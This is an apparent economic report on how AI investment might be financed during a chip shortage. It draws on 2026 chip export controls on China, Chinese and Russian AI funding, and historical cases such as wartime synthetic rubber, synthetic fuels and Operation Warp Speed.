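AI investment then grew. In the third quarter, the four largest hyperscalers spent 84% more than a year earlier, and Microsoft made its October cut because buildings were late, not because it lacked money. The hyperscalers also found buyers for their bonds, which made up 10% of the world's investment-grade issues. On this evidence, a large energy shock and higher interest rates are not enough to stop the strongest companies from building.

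The IMF's warning applied only if the conflict was long, and the shock turned out milder than it might have been. 金融界's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026) reports that in October the IMF judged that the world economy had coped better than expected over the previous six months. Shippers sent some oil by routes that avoided the strait, and governments released emergency reserves. AI spending may also have helped. 华尔街见闻's *从对冲力量到风险源* (2026) reports that the IMF had earlier found that investment in AI and data centres offset part of the damage from the energy shortage. By October the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was listing an unbalanced AI boom, energy and debt among the world's main economic risks.

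The closure affected borrowing costs and energy prices much more than the supply of chips. Fabs in Taiwan and South Korea kept running, so borrowers received the machines they needed to repay their loans. In a long chip shortage, they would not receive those machines. If a war over Taiwan caused the shortage, it would also bring an energy and trade shock, and 2026 offers little evidence of how lenders would respond to both together.

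Neoclouds also had a harder year than the hyperscalers' spending suggests, because higher interest rates made it more difficult for them to raise money. In August, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the finance ministers of the G20 group of large economies that the financial system had remained resilient but that financing costs had increased (summarised in Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). If a chip shortage began under those conditions, the weakest borrowers would already be paying more for their debt.

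Governments would be less able to soften a second shock. They have used up part of their emergency oil, and many have large debts. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that policymakers now have much less room to support their economies than in the past. If a war over Taiwan cut off chips and credit together, AI companies seeking public money would compete with the armed forces, households facing higher fuel bills, and banks short of capital.

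## What happened to AI funding in China and Russia after chip supplies were restricted?

China and Russia come closest to a test of how countries pay for AI when they can't freely buy chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Russia lost its Western suppliers within weeks of invading Ukraine in February 2022. Both countries kept getting some chips, so neither has been through a severe chip shortage. China's largest internet companies now spend more on AI than ever, mostly using their own cash and money from private investors. In Russia, private technology funding almost disappeared, but war and sanctions would have driven most of it away even if Nvidia had kept shipping chips there.

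### How the United States tightened chip sales to China

| Date | What changed | What Chinese buyers could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Nvidia's A100 and H100 and many advanced chipmaking machines needed a US licence | The A800 and H800, versions with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | The A800 and H800 needed a licence too | The H20, a much weaker chip for training |
| December 2024 | New limits on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | The H20, and memory bought earlier |
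| April 2025 | The H20 needed a licence | Chinese chips, and Nvidia chips rented abroad |
| July and August 2025 | Washington agreed to license the H20 again, for 15% of the revenue | The H20, though Beijing discouraged purchases |
| December 2025 | President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers, for a 25% share | The H200, if both governments agreed |
| November 2026 | Data centres abroad that rent out a lot of computing power to Chinese companies needed a licence | Chinese chips, whatever Washington licensed, and small rentals |

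From the summer of 2025, the supply of Nvidia chips to China depended on both the US and Chinese governments. Chinese regulators wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, so Chinese data centres went without some Nvidia chips that Washington would have allowed.

Chinese companies that could not legally buy a top Nvidia processor could also rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* explains. In January 2025, the Biden administration drew up a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.

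The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) aimed its November 2026 rule at these rentals. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarises the terms. Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, far too few to train a leading model. Data centres already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies' data centres there.

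Smugglers also supplied some chips. The Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the April 2025 restriction. Until late 2026, the controls made China's computing power more expensive and worse but never cut it off, so their effect on funding is that of a partial shortage.

### Did Tencent spend less because it could not get chips?

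The best evidence that chip controls held back private spending is that Tencent, which runs the WeChat messaging service, spent less than it had announced it would.

| Period | Tencent's capex |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.4 billion |
| 2024 | 76.8 billion yuan ($10.7 billion) |
| 2025, as analysts read the plan | about 90 billion yuan |
| 2025, actual | about 79 billion yuan |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 13.0 billion yuan |
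| Third quarter of 2026 | 81.4 billion yuan |

Tencent's capital spending tripled in 2024, when the US controls were in their second year. In March 2025 its president, Martin Lau, said that capital spending would rise to a "low teens" percentage of revenue, according to RTÉ's *Tencent to boost AI spending in 2025 after beating Q4 estimates*. Analysts took that to mean about 90 billion yuan, according to KrASIA's *Tencent tempers AI spending as profits rise for a twelfth straight quarter*, and Morningstar gives the same figure. By November the company had dropped the target. Trivium China's *Tencent blames chip supply for lower AI spending* (2025) reports that capital spending in the third quarter was 24% lower than a year earlier.

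The final total was about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion), or 12%, below the analysts' figure. In March 2026 Tencent said it had spent less than it expected because it had trouble getting advanced AI chips (Reuters' *Tencent pledges higher AI investment in 2026* (2026)).

A lack of chips probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Dunya News reports that Tencent spent 39 billion yuan in the last quarter of 2024, about half of that year's total, so it entered 2025 with plenty of new equipment. In November 2025 it told investors that it had enough GPUs for its own needs. Lau was answering an analyst who asked whether Tencent was investing too little, and a manager in that position would rather blame suppliers than admit to caution. Morningstar had noted in the spring that Tencent was keeping its chip orders flexible in case demand changed.

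Still, Lau's two statements are consistent. TMTPost reports that Lau said chip supply was limiting Tencent's cloud business, which rents computing power to other companies. Tencent could fill its own needs first and turn away outside customers. Such a shortage reduces spending on the least urgent use of chips, which for Tencent was the rental business.

Spending then rebounded. Tencent's capex in the third quarter of 2026 was 527% higher than a year earlier and exceeded its total for all of 2025. The increase was so large partly because the third quarter of 2025 was unusually weak, and higher prices account for some of the rest. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* reports that Lau expected equipment to stay expensive until 2028. Tencent was also paying in advance under long-term contracts. These payments helped push its free cash flow below zero, according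 to Telecompaper's *Tencent Q3 revenues rise 8%*.

### What Chinese companies expect from the 2026 rule

Tencent and Alibaba, the e-commerce company that owns China's largest cloud business, reported financial results within days of the new rule. Their managers expected much more trouble training models than running them.

*Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) quotes Tencent's strategy chief, James Mitchell, as saying that the company saw no impact on its cloud business because that business mainly runs finished models. Mitchell said a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips could do this work. Lau said "It sets everyone back in China" and accepted that the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model would take longer to train.

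Alibaba's cloud revenue grew by 53% in the third quarter of 2026, but its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said growth might slow to between 30 and 45% in 2027 and return to 50% or more by 2028. That would leave cloud revenue in 2027 5 to 15% lower than if it had grown by 53% again. TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* reports that Alibaba may also cut its plan to run more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, and that its capital spending may fall somewhat.

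Wu still kept the target of $100 billion in yearly cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030. To reach it with fewer data centres, Alibaba would have to earn more from each one. Analysts at the bank Mizuho thought this was possible, according to ifeng's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026). They argued that scarce computing power could support cloud prices and profit margins, and described the rule's effect as a delay. They raised their price target for Alibaba's US-listed shares from $200 to $205.

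The next morning Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose about 2% while the city's main technology index fell nearly 4%. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the shares had already lost about 43% of their value that year, but investors did not treat a chip restriction and a possible cut in capital spending as a disaster for a company with a large existing business.

Wu said that Alibaba would instead invest more actively in Chinese computing power, above all in chips from its own design unit, T-Head. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* reports that Wu expected Chinese chips to become the main source of growth in cloud revenue. T-Head's next generation is due to enter mass production in 2027 and 2028, so for a year or more Alibaba will have lost some foreign chips and not yet have enough of its own.

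So far, Alibaba has paid for its data centres without much help from the state. In February 2025 it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan over three years. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports capex of 67.8 billion yuan for the second quarter of 2026 and 50.5 billion for the third, together 31% of the three-year promise. Alibaba attributed the growth to more computing capacity, more expensive chip components and purchases of ordinary processors for AI agents.

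Alibaba's profit in the June quarter fell 75% from a year earlier as it invested in AI (ABC News, *Alibaba quarterly profit drops 75% as AI investment spending grows*, 2026). In the September quarter it spent 34.5 billion yuan more than its operations brought in. It had 488 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments, enough to cover a shortfall of that size every quarter for three and a half years. In August it had also sold about HK$80 billion ($10 billion) of new shares to pay for AI.

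ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, budgeted over 150 billion yuan for 2025, more than either Tencent or Alibaba had spent the year before. TrendForce's *China's AI Boom Continues* (2025) cites a report that ByteDance would spend up to 40 billion yuan on AI chips bought inside China.

These sums are still small by American standards. Tencent and Alibaba together spent about $19.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, less than a tenth of what the four largest American hyperscalers spent. Chinese companies had fewer chips to buy, but they also had smaller cloud businesses and less profit to invest, so the gap doesn't measure how much the controls reduced their spending.

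### State money for chips, mixed money for models

The Chinese government has responded to the controls mainly by paying for chip production. Its national semiconductor investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, has raised money three times.

| Fund | Year | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| First Big Fund | 2014 | 139 billion yuan |
| Second Big Fund | 2019 | 204 billion yuan |
| Third Big Fund | 2024 | 344 billion yuan |
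| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 2025 | 60 billion yuan |
| National Venture Capital Guidance Fund | 2025 | 100 billion yuan from the central government |

The third Big Fund is as large as the first two together. The finance ministry is its largest shareholder, and China's six biggest state-owned banks supplied about a third of the capital. The fund is meant to finance the parts of the chip supply chain where China depends on foreign suppliers, such as chipmaking machines, materials and high-bandwidth memory.

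Adding up the amounts in the table would overstate public support, because most of the AI fund's money came from the third Big Fund. The venture fund is also meant to last 20 years and attract up to 1 trillion yuan, much of it from local governments and private investors. But the table leaves out tax breaks, cheap electricity, local subsidies and loans from state banks. In January 2025, Bank of China alone promised 1 trillion yuan of support over five years for AI companies and their suppliers.

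Alibaba and Tencent spend far faster than these funds. At their pace in the third quarter of 2026, the two companies would spend the equivalent of the third Big Fund's entire capital in about eight months, while the fund will take years to invest it. The fund finances chip plants and toolmakers that the companies would probably not finance alone. The state took on the slow, risky work of replacing foreign suppliers, and the companies bought whatever chips they could get.

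Funding for AI developers is more mixed. Zhipu, a start-up that grew out of Tsinghua University, received 1.8 billion yuan from investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu in March 2025, two months after the United States put it on a trade blacklist. In January 2026 Zhipu and its rival MiniMax each raised more than $500 million by listing in Hong Kong.

DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models surprised investors around the world in January 2025, was long funded entirely by the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. When the company held its first funding round in 2026, Liang led it and kept control, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

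DeepSeek's second funding round, in October, raised nearly $16 billion, almost twice the capital of the national AI fund. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes the investors as a mix of well-known technology backers and some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. Company records summarised in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* list Tencent, the battery maker CATL and several private funds, alongside the state-owned telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom.

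State investment in a company does not show that private money was unavailable. Tencent or a private fund might well have bought a larger stake in DeepSeek if the state investors had stayed away. Beijing may have invested to gain influence over an important company or a share of its profits. The case that public money replaced private money is a little stronger for Zhipu, because the American blacklist made it less attractive to foreign investors.

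### The fall in Chinese AI shares

Beijing has also encouraged households to put their savings into technology shares, but this source of funding was in trouble by the autumn of 2026. The STAR 50, an index of leading companies on Shanghai's technology exchange, fell by 40% in less than four months, losing about $480 billion in value, according to AsiaOne's *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026).

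The fall followed an equally steep rise. ChinaTechNews' *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* (2026) reports that the index had gained about 75% between April and June. Taken together, the rise and the fall left the index at

1.75 × 0.60 = 1.05

times its level at the start of April, so investors who had bought before the rally had lost nothing. Those who bought in June paid nearly 250 times the companies' past earnings. Even after the fall, the index stood at about 100 times earnings, compared with 30 for the Nasdaq 100.

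AsiaOne found no single trigger for the fall in share prices. Traders blamed high prices, tax bills and the threat that the United States and other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centres. Two makers of optical parts, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, lost roughly 60% of their value as Washington moved towards such a ban. ChinaTechNews' *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* (2026) also cites doubts about whether Chinese AI would ever be profitable, oil at more than $111 a barrel, and yields of nearly 5% on US government bonds.

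These explanations don't include a chip shortage, and the timing doesn't suggest one. The rule against renting chips abroad came three weeks after the reports of the 40% fall. The Chinese chip designers MetaX and Moore Threads, which gain customers when Nvidia's products are unavailable, lost half their value. If investors had been worried about foreign chip supply, those two companies should have done better than the rest. The threatened bans concerned what China could sell, and the fall looks more like the loss of confidence that Bloomberg Economics modelled than the effect of a shortage.

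The export controls left Chinese chipmakers with little competition from Nvidia at home, which may have helped to inflate their share prices. MetaX shares rose by 700% on their debut in December 2025. In a worldwide shortage, investors might similarly bid up any company with a working chip factory and later find that they had paid too much.

The crash will probably make it harder for Chinese AI companies to raise money. Hong Hao, an investment manager in Hong Kong, told AsiaOne that the crash would "put a stop" to many planned listings. Yet DeepSeek raised its $16 billion in the same month. Established developers with rich backers could still raise money while small investors were selling, but companies that needed a stock-market listing had to wait.

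### Russia's private money left with the foreign investors

Russia lost its chip suppliers much more suddenly than China did. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States announced export controls that also covered chips made abroad with American technology. Nvidia, AMD and Intel soon stopped their sales, and TSMC stopped making the processors that Russian companies had designed. Russia has no fab that can produce a modern AI chip.

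Russia regained part of its supply through middlemen in other countries. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months, for about $300 million. If each server held eight AI chips, the shipments contained nearly 8,900. That many would be useful to one developer, but Meta alone planned to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so nobody outside the government can say how many AI chips have arrived in total.

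Yandex, Russia's leading search company, shows what happened to private capital. Its Dutch parent company was listed on Nasdaq and worth about $30 billion in late 2021. Nasdaq suspended trading in its shares four days after the invasion of Ukraine. In 2024 the parent sold its Russian businesses for 475 billion roubles ($5.2 billion) to a group of Russian investors, including managers and a fund owned by the oil company Lukoil. Moscow required foreign owners to sell at a discount of at least half.

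The parent kept a data centre in Finland, some smaller businesses and more than a thousand staff, and renamed itself Nebius. This is the neocloud whose shares fell sharply in November 2026. Five months after the sale, it raised $700 million from investors including Nvidia. The Russian Yandex still develops its own AI models, but its funding now comes from its own profits, Russian lenders and shareholders in Moscow.

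The other leading developer is Sber, Russia's largest bank, which makes the GigaChat models and is just over half state-owned. Sber earned 1.58 trillion roubles in 2024, about 50 times the roughly 31.5 billion roubles ($420 million at pre-war exchange rates) budgeted for the government's AI programme for all of 2021 to 2024. Only a small part of Sber's earnings can go to AI, because it pays half its profit to shareholders and also has to fund its banking business. Even so, a state-controlled company's commercial income looks like a much larger source of AI money in Russia than the public budget.

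Little private venture funding is left in Russia. Russian market trackers counted more than $2 billion of deals in 2021 and around a tenth of that or less in 2023. Their counts differ and cover all kinds of technology, and no comparable series exists for AI alone. The government's goals are also modest. Its AI strategy, revised in 2024, aims to raise the country's AI computing power from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second) by 2030. About 1,000 to 15,000 H100 chips would meet that goal, depending on how precise the calculations have to be.

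### How much did the chip restrictions cause?

| Measure | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Chip access | Weaker Nvidia chips, rentals abroad, smuggling, growing domestic production | Imports through third countries, no advanced domestic production |
| Company capex | Fell short in 2025, reached records in 2026 | No reliable total for AI |
| Venture funding | Fell by more than half from 2021 to 2023, then partly recovered | Fell by about nine-tenths from 2021 to 2023 |
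| Public funding | Large, and mainly for chips | Small |
| Ownership of leading developers | Mostly private, with growing state stakes | A state-controlled bank, and a company sold to domestic investors |

Venture funding in China fell after the controls began, but the decline had started earlier. Stanford University's AI Index estimates how much private investors put into AI companies each year. The figures below come from successive editions, so small differences between years may reflect revisions in method. They don't include capital spending by companies such as Tencent.

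| Year | China | United States | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $17.2bn | $52.9bn | 33% |
| 2022 | $13.4bn | $47.4bn | 28% |
| 2023 | $7.8bn | $67.2bn | 12% |
| 2024 | $9.3bn | $109.1bn | 9% |

About 40% of the fall between 2021 and 2023 came in 2022, when the controls applied for less than three months. Chinese regulators had begun a crackdown on technology companies in late 2020, when they stopped the share sale of Alibaba's payments affiliate, Ant. The property slump that started in 2021 made households and local governments poorer. Either the crackdown or the slump could have deterred investors from backing start-ups without any change in chip supply.

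The sharper fall came in 2023, when American investment was growing again. The lack of chips may have contributed, but so did other American policies. In August 2023 President Biden ordered limits on US investment in Chinese AI and chip companies, which took effect in January 2025. Foreign funds started to leave earlier because they expected the limits. A worldwide chip shortage would not come with a ban on investing, so the Chinese figures probably overstate how much a shortage would reduce venture capital.

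Tencent and Alibaba faced the same American rules and the same pressure from Beijing, but Alibaba spent more than twice as much. In the third quarter of 2025, Tencent's capex was 13 billion yuan and Alibaba's was about 31.5 billion, a figure calculated from its growth in the following year. Chip supply can't explain that difference. Alibaba had a bigger cloud business and designed some of its own chips, and its managers had promised investors a large expansion. A company's plans evidently mattered at least as much as the national supply of chips.

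In Russia, the effects of the chip restrictions are almost impossible to separate from those of other shocks, because the country lost chip supplies, foreign shareholders and much of its banks' access to the international financial system within weeks. Russia's digital minister said that about 100,000 IT workers left the country in 2022. From October 2024 to June 2025 the central bank kept its interest rate at 21%, so bank deposits paid about 20% a year, which made risky start-ups look like a poor investment. Nasdaq also stopped trading Yandex shares before a chip shortage could have affected the company's business. The state's role had already grown before the war, when companies close to the government took control of VK, Russia's largest social media group, in December 2021.

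Nebius recovered once it was outside Russia and could buy chips and accept foreign money. Its recovery doesn't show whether the lack of chips or the lack of foreign money had been the bigger obstacle, but it does show that capital and staff can move to a country that still has chips. In a worldwide shortage, they would have no such country to move to.

### What would carry over to a worldwide drought

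The difference between training and running models would probably carry over best to a general chip shortage, because it depends on how chips are used. Tencent and Alibaba could serve customers with weaker or fewer chips, but training their next models would take longer, and developers everywhere would face the same problem. The Chinese companies, though, could still add domestic chips each year, while few buyers could add any in a general shortage. Their calm about serving customers is therefore a better guide to the first year of a shortage than to the third.

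Tencent's record also supports the argument that profitable companies postpone spending when they can't get chips and spend more when they can. But it covers a shortfall of about 12% in a single year, and Tencent could buy or rent substitutes throughout. A 90% cut lasting three years would test shareholders' patience much more.

Fear of rivals also sustained AI funding in China. Alibaba had to build quickly because American developers were pulling ahead, and Beijing had the same reason to support chipmaking. A worldwide chip shortage would ease that fear and remove one of governments' arguments for spending, but they would still want a secure supply of chips for their armed forces and industries.

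China's support for chip factories is a useful but imperfect precedent. China launched its first two Big Funds before the main export controls, so the policy does not depend on an emergency. But the controls have no end date, so a Chinese chipmaker can expect its customers to need it for many years. A fab built during a chip shortage could not count on that demand once TSMC's plants reopened, so governments might have to bear a larger share of its cost.

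In Russia, a state-controlled bank became one of the country's two main AI developers without any large public AI programme, because its private competitors had lost their investors. The state's share of AI funding can therefore rise even when government spending barely increases and total funding shrinks, so the share alone is an unreliable measure of a shift to state funding.

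## When have governments paid for what private investors could not supply?

Governments have sometimes paid for new industries during a shortage, and at other times have let investors abandon an industry. The United States financed a synthetic rubber industry in the Second World War, set up a corporation to support substitutes for oil in 1980, and ordered COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 before anyone knew whether they worked. The US government started no comparable programme when telecommunications investment collapsed between 2000 and 2002. Four American cases can't establish a general rule, but they give some idea of when governments spend, what they buy and how long they keep paying.

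### The rubber plants of 1942

Japan captured Singapore in February 1942 and soon controlled nearly all of Southeast Asia's rubber plantations. The United States lost 97% of its natural rubber supply as a result, according to *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026). American industry used about 781,000 long tons in 1941 (a long ton is 2,240 pounds). The national stockpile peaked in April 1942 at 634,000 long tons, enough for about ten months at that rate.

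Chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber from two ingredients, butadiene and styrene. Standard Oil of New Jersey claimed the American rights to the leading process, which came from its German partner IG Farben. But butadiene had no other commercial use, and synthetic rubber might have no buyers once natural rubber became available again. Field's *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* (2023 draft) reports that companies would not risk their own money under these conditions. In late 1939 Standard asked for a subsidy or a guaranteed buyer. In January 1941 it offered to pay a quarter of the cost of a butadiene plant if the government financed the rest.

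Nothing came of the offer. Jesse Jones, who controlled the main federal lending agency, doubted that the country would lose its rubber supply. In February 1941 he cancelled the whole synthetic rubber plan, refusing to pay for "expensive plants" except in an "extraordinary emergency". He did not object to public investment in general; in the 1930s the same agency had put capital into struggling banks and made a profit.

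In mid-1941, the US production target for synthetic rubber was 40,000 tons a year. Officials raised the annual target to 400,000 tons one month after Pearl Harbor and to 845,000 by September 1942. The government paid about $700 million for 51 plants, which oil, chemical and rubber companies ran. That spending equaled roughly 0.4% of US economic output in 1942, and the same share today would be about $130 billion. Running the plants cost another $2 million a day, so Field estimates that construction and two years of operation cost just over $2 billion, as much as the Manhattan Project.

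The plants made about 1.34 million long tons of synthetic rubber during the war, but in 1943 they delivered less than half of the 400,000 tons planned. Output approached the targets in 1944. Manufacturers had to blend some natural rubber into almost every product, however, and when they ran short of it, synthetic rubber piled up unused. A government that paid only for processor fabs during a chip shortage could likewise end up with processors that go unused for lack of memory or packaging.

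A larger stockpile of natural rubber would have been cheaper. Field estimates that buying and storing enough to replace the plants' entire wartime output would have cost about $780 million, a little over a third of the actual bill. Natural rubber keeps for three to five years, whereas AI chips would lose much more of their value in storage. A stockpile of a metal such as gallium would not have that problem.

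### Why it took until 1955 to sell the plants

The government still owned most of its rubber capacity ten years after the war. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo 1959), a study for the US Senate, traces the attempts to sell it. Officials first planned a sale in 1946 but found too few buyers, and the Korean War stopped another attempt. Congress passed a disposal law in August 1953, and in January 1955 a commission recommended buyers for most of the plants.

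Competition for the plants was weak. Except for one in Los Angeles, each plant that combined butadiene with styrene drew only one bid, from the company or companies already running it. The eight butadiene plants drew 15 bids, and in all but one case the winner had links to the previous operator. Solo attributes this to the wartime arrangement. The operators had trained staff, years of private research and control of much of the market, so outsiders had little reason to bid.

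Canada instead set up a state-owned company, Polymer, which gradually took over the plant from its private operators and was running all its own facilities by 1951. Polymer sold its products on the open market and paid dividends to the treasury. A government selling an advanced fab would have even fewer potential buyers than the rubber commission did, since few companies besides TSMC, Samsung and Intel could run it.

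For ten years, the American sale contracts let the government demand rubber capacity back within 180 days. Solo considered this weak protection, because the necessary workers and equipment would be scarce in the kind of emergency that would lead the government to use this right.

### Substitutes for oil

Samuelson (1976), in *The U.S. government synthetic rubber program, 1941-1955*, looked for lessons in the rubber programme that the federal energy research agency could use to bring new technology to market. After two sharp rises in the price of oil, Congress tried to create another substitute industry. The *Energy Security Act* (1980) set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help companies make oil and gas from coal and shale. The goal was 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992.

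This time private companies were to own most of the plants, with help from public loans and guarantees. Under a price guarantee, the state pays the difference when the market price falls below an agreed level. If the guaranteed price is $40 a barrel, the state pays $5 a barrel when oil sells for $35 and $25 when it sells for $15, so it pays most when oil is cheap and the country least needs the plants' fuel.

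Congress wanted funding to begin before the new Synthetic Fuels Corporation had hired its staff. *A Billion Here A Billion There* (1980) describes a "fast start" programme that let federal agencies offer loans and guarantees at once, under a law meant for national defence. The Heritage Foundation's *Salvaging the Synthetic Fuels Corporation*, a critical account, puts the sum for these early projects at roughly $5 billion.

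The industry struggled despite having government money available. In February 1983 the corporation still had $14.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (1983). Yet the service thought that producing even 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987, or 6 to 12% of the original goal, would be a major achievement. *Synthetic Fuels Corporation* (Rudolph, 2025) blames a lack of interest among the major oil companies, a sudden drop in oil prices and budget cuts. Exxon had abandoned its large shale project in Colorado in May 1982.

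The US government also lost money on a plant that worked. A group of energy companies used federal loan guarantees to build a plant in North Dakota that turned coal into gas. After energy prices fell, the owners defaulted on about $1.5 billion of debt in 1985. The government took over the plant and later sold it to a buyer that kept it running. A fab that opened just as Taiwan's plants recovered could likewise be technically sound but unable to repay its loans.

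Congress had promised to keep the U.S. Synthetic Fuels Corporation open until at least September 1992. But *The Death of Synfuels*, in Resources, reports that President Reagan signed a bill in December 1985 to close it the following April. From 7 April 1986, the U.S. Code barred new awards and changes to existing ones. A chipmaker deciding whether to build a factory would therefore be wise to value a signed purchase contract above a government's promise of a long programme.

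### Vaccines ordered before they worked

Operation Warp Speed began in May 2020 as a partnership between the US health and defence departments. Its goal was 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. According to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, vaccine companies began large-scale manufacturing while clinical trials were still under way. In some cases the government took on the financial risk that a vaccine would fail and the doses already made would be useless.

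Private investment continued in this case. Pfizer paid for its own development and manufacturing, and the only government support it accepted was advance orders (Congressional Research Service, 2022). Other companies also received public money for development or factories.

The government spread its orders over six companies and three vaccine technologies. If each vaccine had an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work was

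1 − 0.5⁶ ≈ 98%.

All six vaccines targeted the same virus, so their real chances of success were not independent, but ordering from several companies still reduced the risk. It also meant paying for some failures and delays. According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022), the government contracted for 1.7 billion doses, including 500 million from three companies whose vaccines still had no US authorisation in January 2022.

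Vaccinations began in December 2020, ahead of schedule, but mass production came more slowly. By the end of January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they were due to supply by the end of March. Some manufacturers waited four to 12 weeks for materials that had once arrived in less than a week. The government gave 18 supply contracts priority over other customers' orders, sped up visas for foreign engineers and lent military staff to check quality. Chipmakers would need similar help, since money alone does not get a company its machines sooner.

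Under Operation Warp Speed, the US health and defence departments had committed at least $29.8 billion and acquired more than 673 million doses of authorised Covid-19 vaccines by September 2021. That sum equals about two weeks of the capital spending that the four largest hyperscalers planned for 2026. The partnership ended at the close of 2021, and the health department took over its remaining work.

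### The telecommunications crash

The telecommunications crash involved a surplus, not a shortage. Companies had laid far more optical fibre than they needed, and some left more than 90% of it unused. The OECD's *After the Telecommunications Bubble* explains that traffic grew less than companies had expected and that those in severe financial trouble cut their investment sharply. According to rough figures from the website Caslon, spending on telecoms infrastructure in the OECD's mostly rich member countries fell from about $230 billion in 2000 to $194 billion in 2001, and American carriers may have cut theirs by another 47% in 2002.

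The damage spread beyond telecoms. The New York Fed calls the fall in business investment, particularly in information technology, a major factor behind the 2001 recession. Some people called for public support of the established phone companies, but Congress instead chose tax cuts for business investment of every kind. *Economic Repercussions of the Stock Market Bubble*, a 2003 report from Congress's Joint Economic Committee, predicted that the cuts would raise the returns on new equipment.

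The government had little reason to do more for the industry itself. Creditors of bankrupt carriers typically exchanged their bonds for shares in the reorganised company, and the cables stayed in the ground. If investors lost faith in AI while chips were plentiful, governments would be in a similar position. They could rent computing power cheaply without paying anyone to build more, although AI chips would lose value much sooner than fibre did.

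### Where private money stood in each case

| | Synthetic rubber | Synthetic fuels | Telecommunications | COVID-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What ran short | Natural rubber | Oil, until prices fell | Nothing | Vaccines |
| Private money | Would not come without public support | Lost interest as oil got cheaper | Left | Stayed |
| What the state paid for | Plants and their operation | Loans and guarantees | General tax cuts | Development, factories and doses |
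| Who ran the work | Companies | Mostly companies | Companies | Companies |
| Public money | About $2.2 billion | $14.9 billion available in 1983, most of it never used | No special fund | At least $29.8 billion |
| When the state withdrew | 1955 | 1986 | Never stepped in | End of 2021 |

In all three programmes, the state paid for things that companies had not yet found worth the risk, rather than replacing investors who had been funding the work and then left. In the one case where private money fled, the government mostly did not replace it. This is not a rule, because the state did replace missing private capital in Jones's bank rescue in the 1930s. But depositors and businesses all over the country relied on those banks. An AI developer that asked for similar help would have to show that its failure would hurt many people besides its shareholders.

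The form of support affected how easily the government could end its involvement. A purchase contract ends when the supplier has delivered, but a government that owns a factory has to find a buyer or keep running it.

### What it would cost to guarantee a fab

A company that builds a fab during a chip shortage risks opening it after the shortage has ended. Suppose the fab costs $20 billion. It will be worth $30 billion if chips are still scarce when it opens, but only $6 billion if Taiwan's plants are running again. The government offers to pay the company a fixed sum in the second case, just large enough for the company to break even on average.

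| Chance that chips are still scarce | Average value of the fab | Payment needed in the bad case | Average cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $24.0bn | None | None |
| 50% | $18.0bn | $4.0bn | $2.0bn |
| 25% | $12.0bn | $10.7bn | $8.0bn |
| 10% | $8.4bn | $12.9bn | $11.6bn |

If the shortage has an even chance of continuing, a guarantee with an average cost of $2 billion is enough to get a $20 billion fab built, and the state pays nothing if the shortage does continue. If the chance is only one in ten, the state would be paying for more than half of a fab that the country would probably not need.

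A lasting shortage therefore makes public support cheaper, and if companies are confident enough that it will last, they need no support. Governments have the best case for paying when a shortage is doing serious harm but might end before a new plant can open. That was true of rubber, because nobody in 1942 knew how long the war would last. For oil, the government kept offering support after the shortage had eased, but companies lost interest anyway.

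### Does public money replace private research spending?

Economists have studied how public funding affects private spending more closely for research than for factories. If a government pays for work that a company would have done anyway, the company can cut its own budget, an effect called crowding out. Public money can also increase private spending, or crowd it in, for instance by paying for a laboratory that makes further projects cheaper.

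In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen tested how government-funded research affects companies' own research spending, using data on industries in OECD countries and on French firms. A simple comparison could mislead because governments may support industries that are already growing, so they used changes in defence research budgets, which depend largely on military and political events. They predicted each industry's share of those budgets from its usual importance to defence. They found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to raise their own research spending by 5 to 6%.

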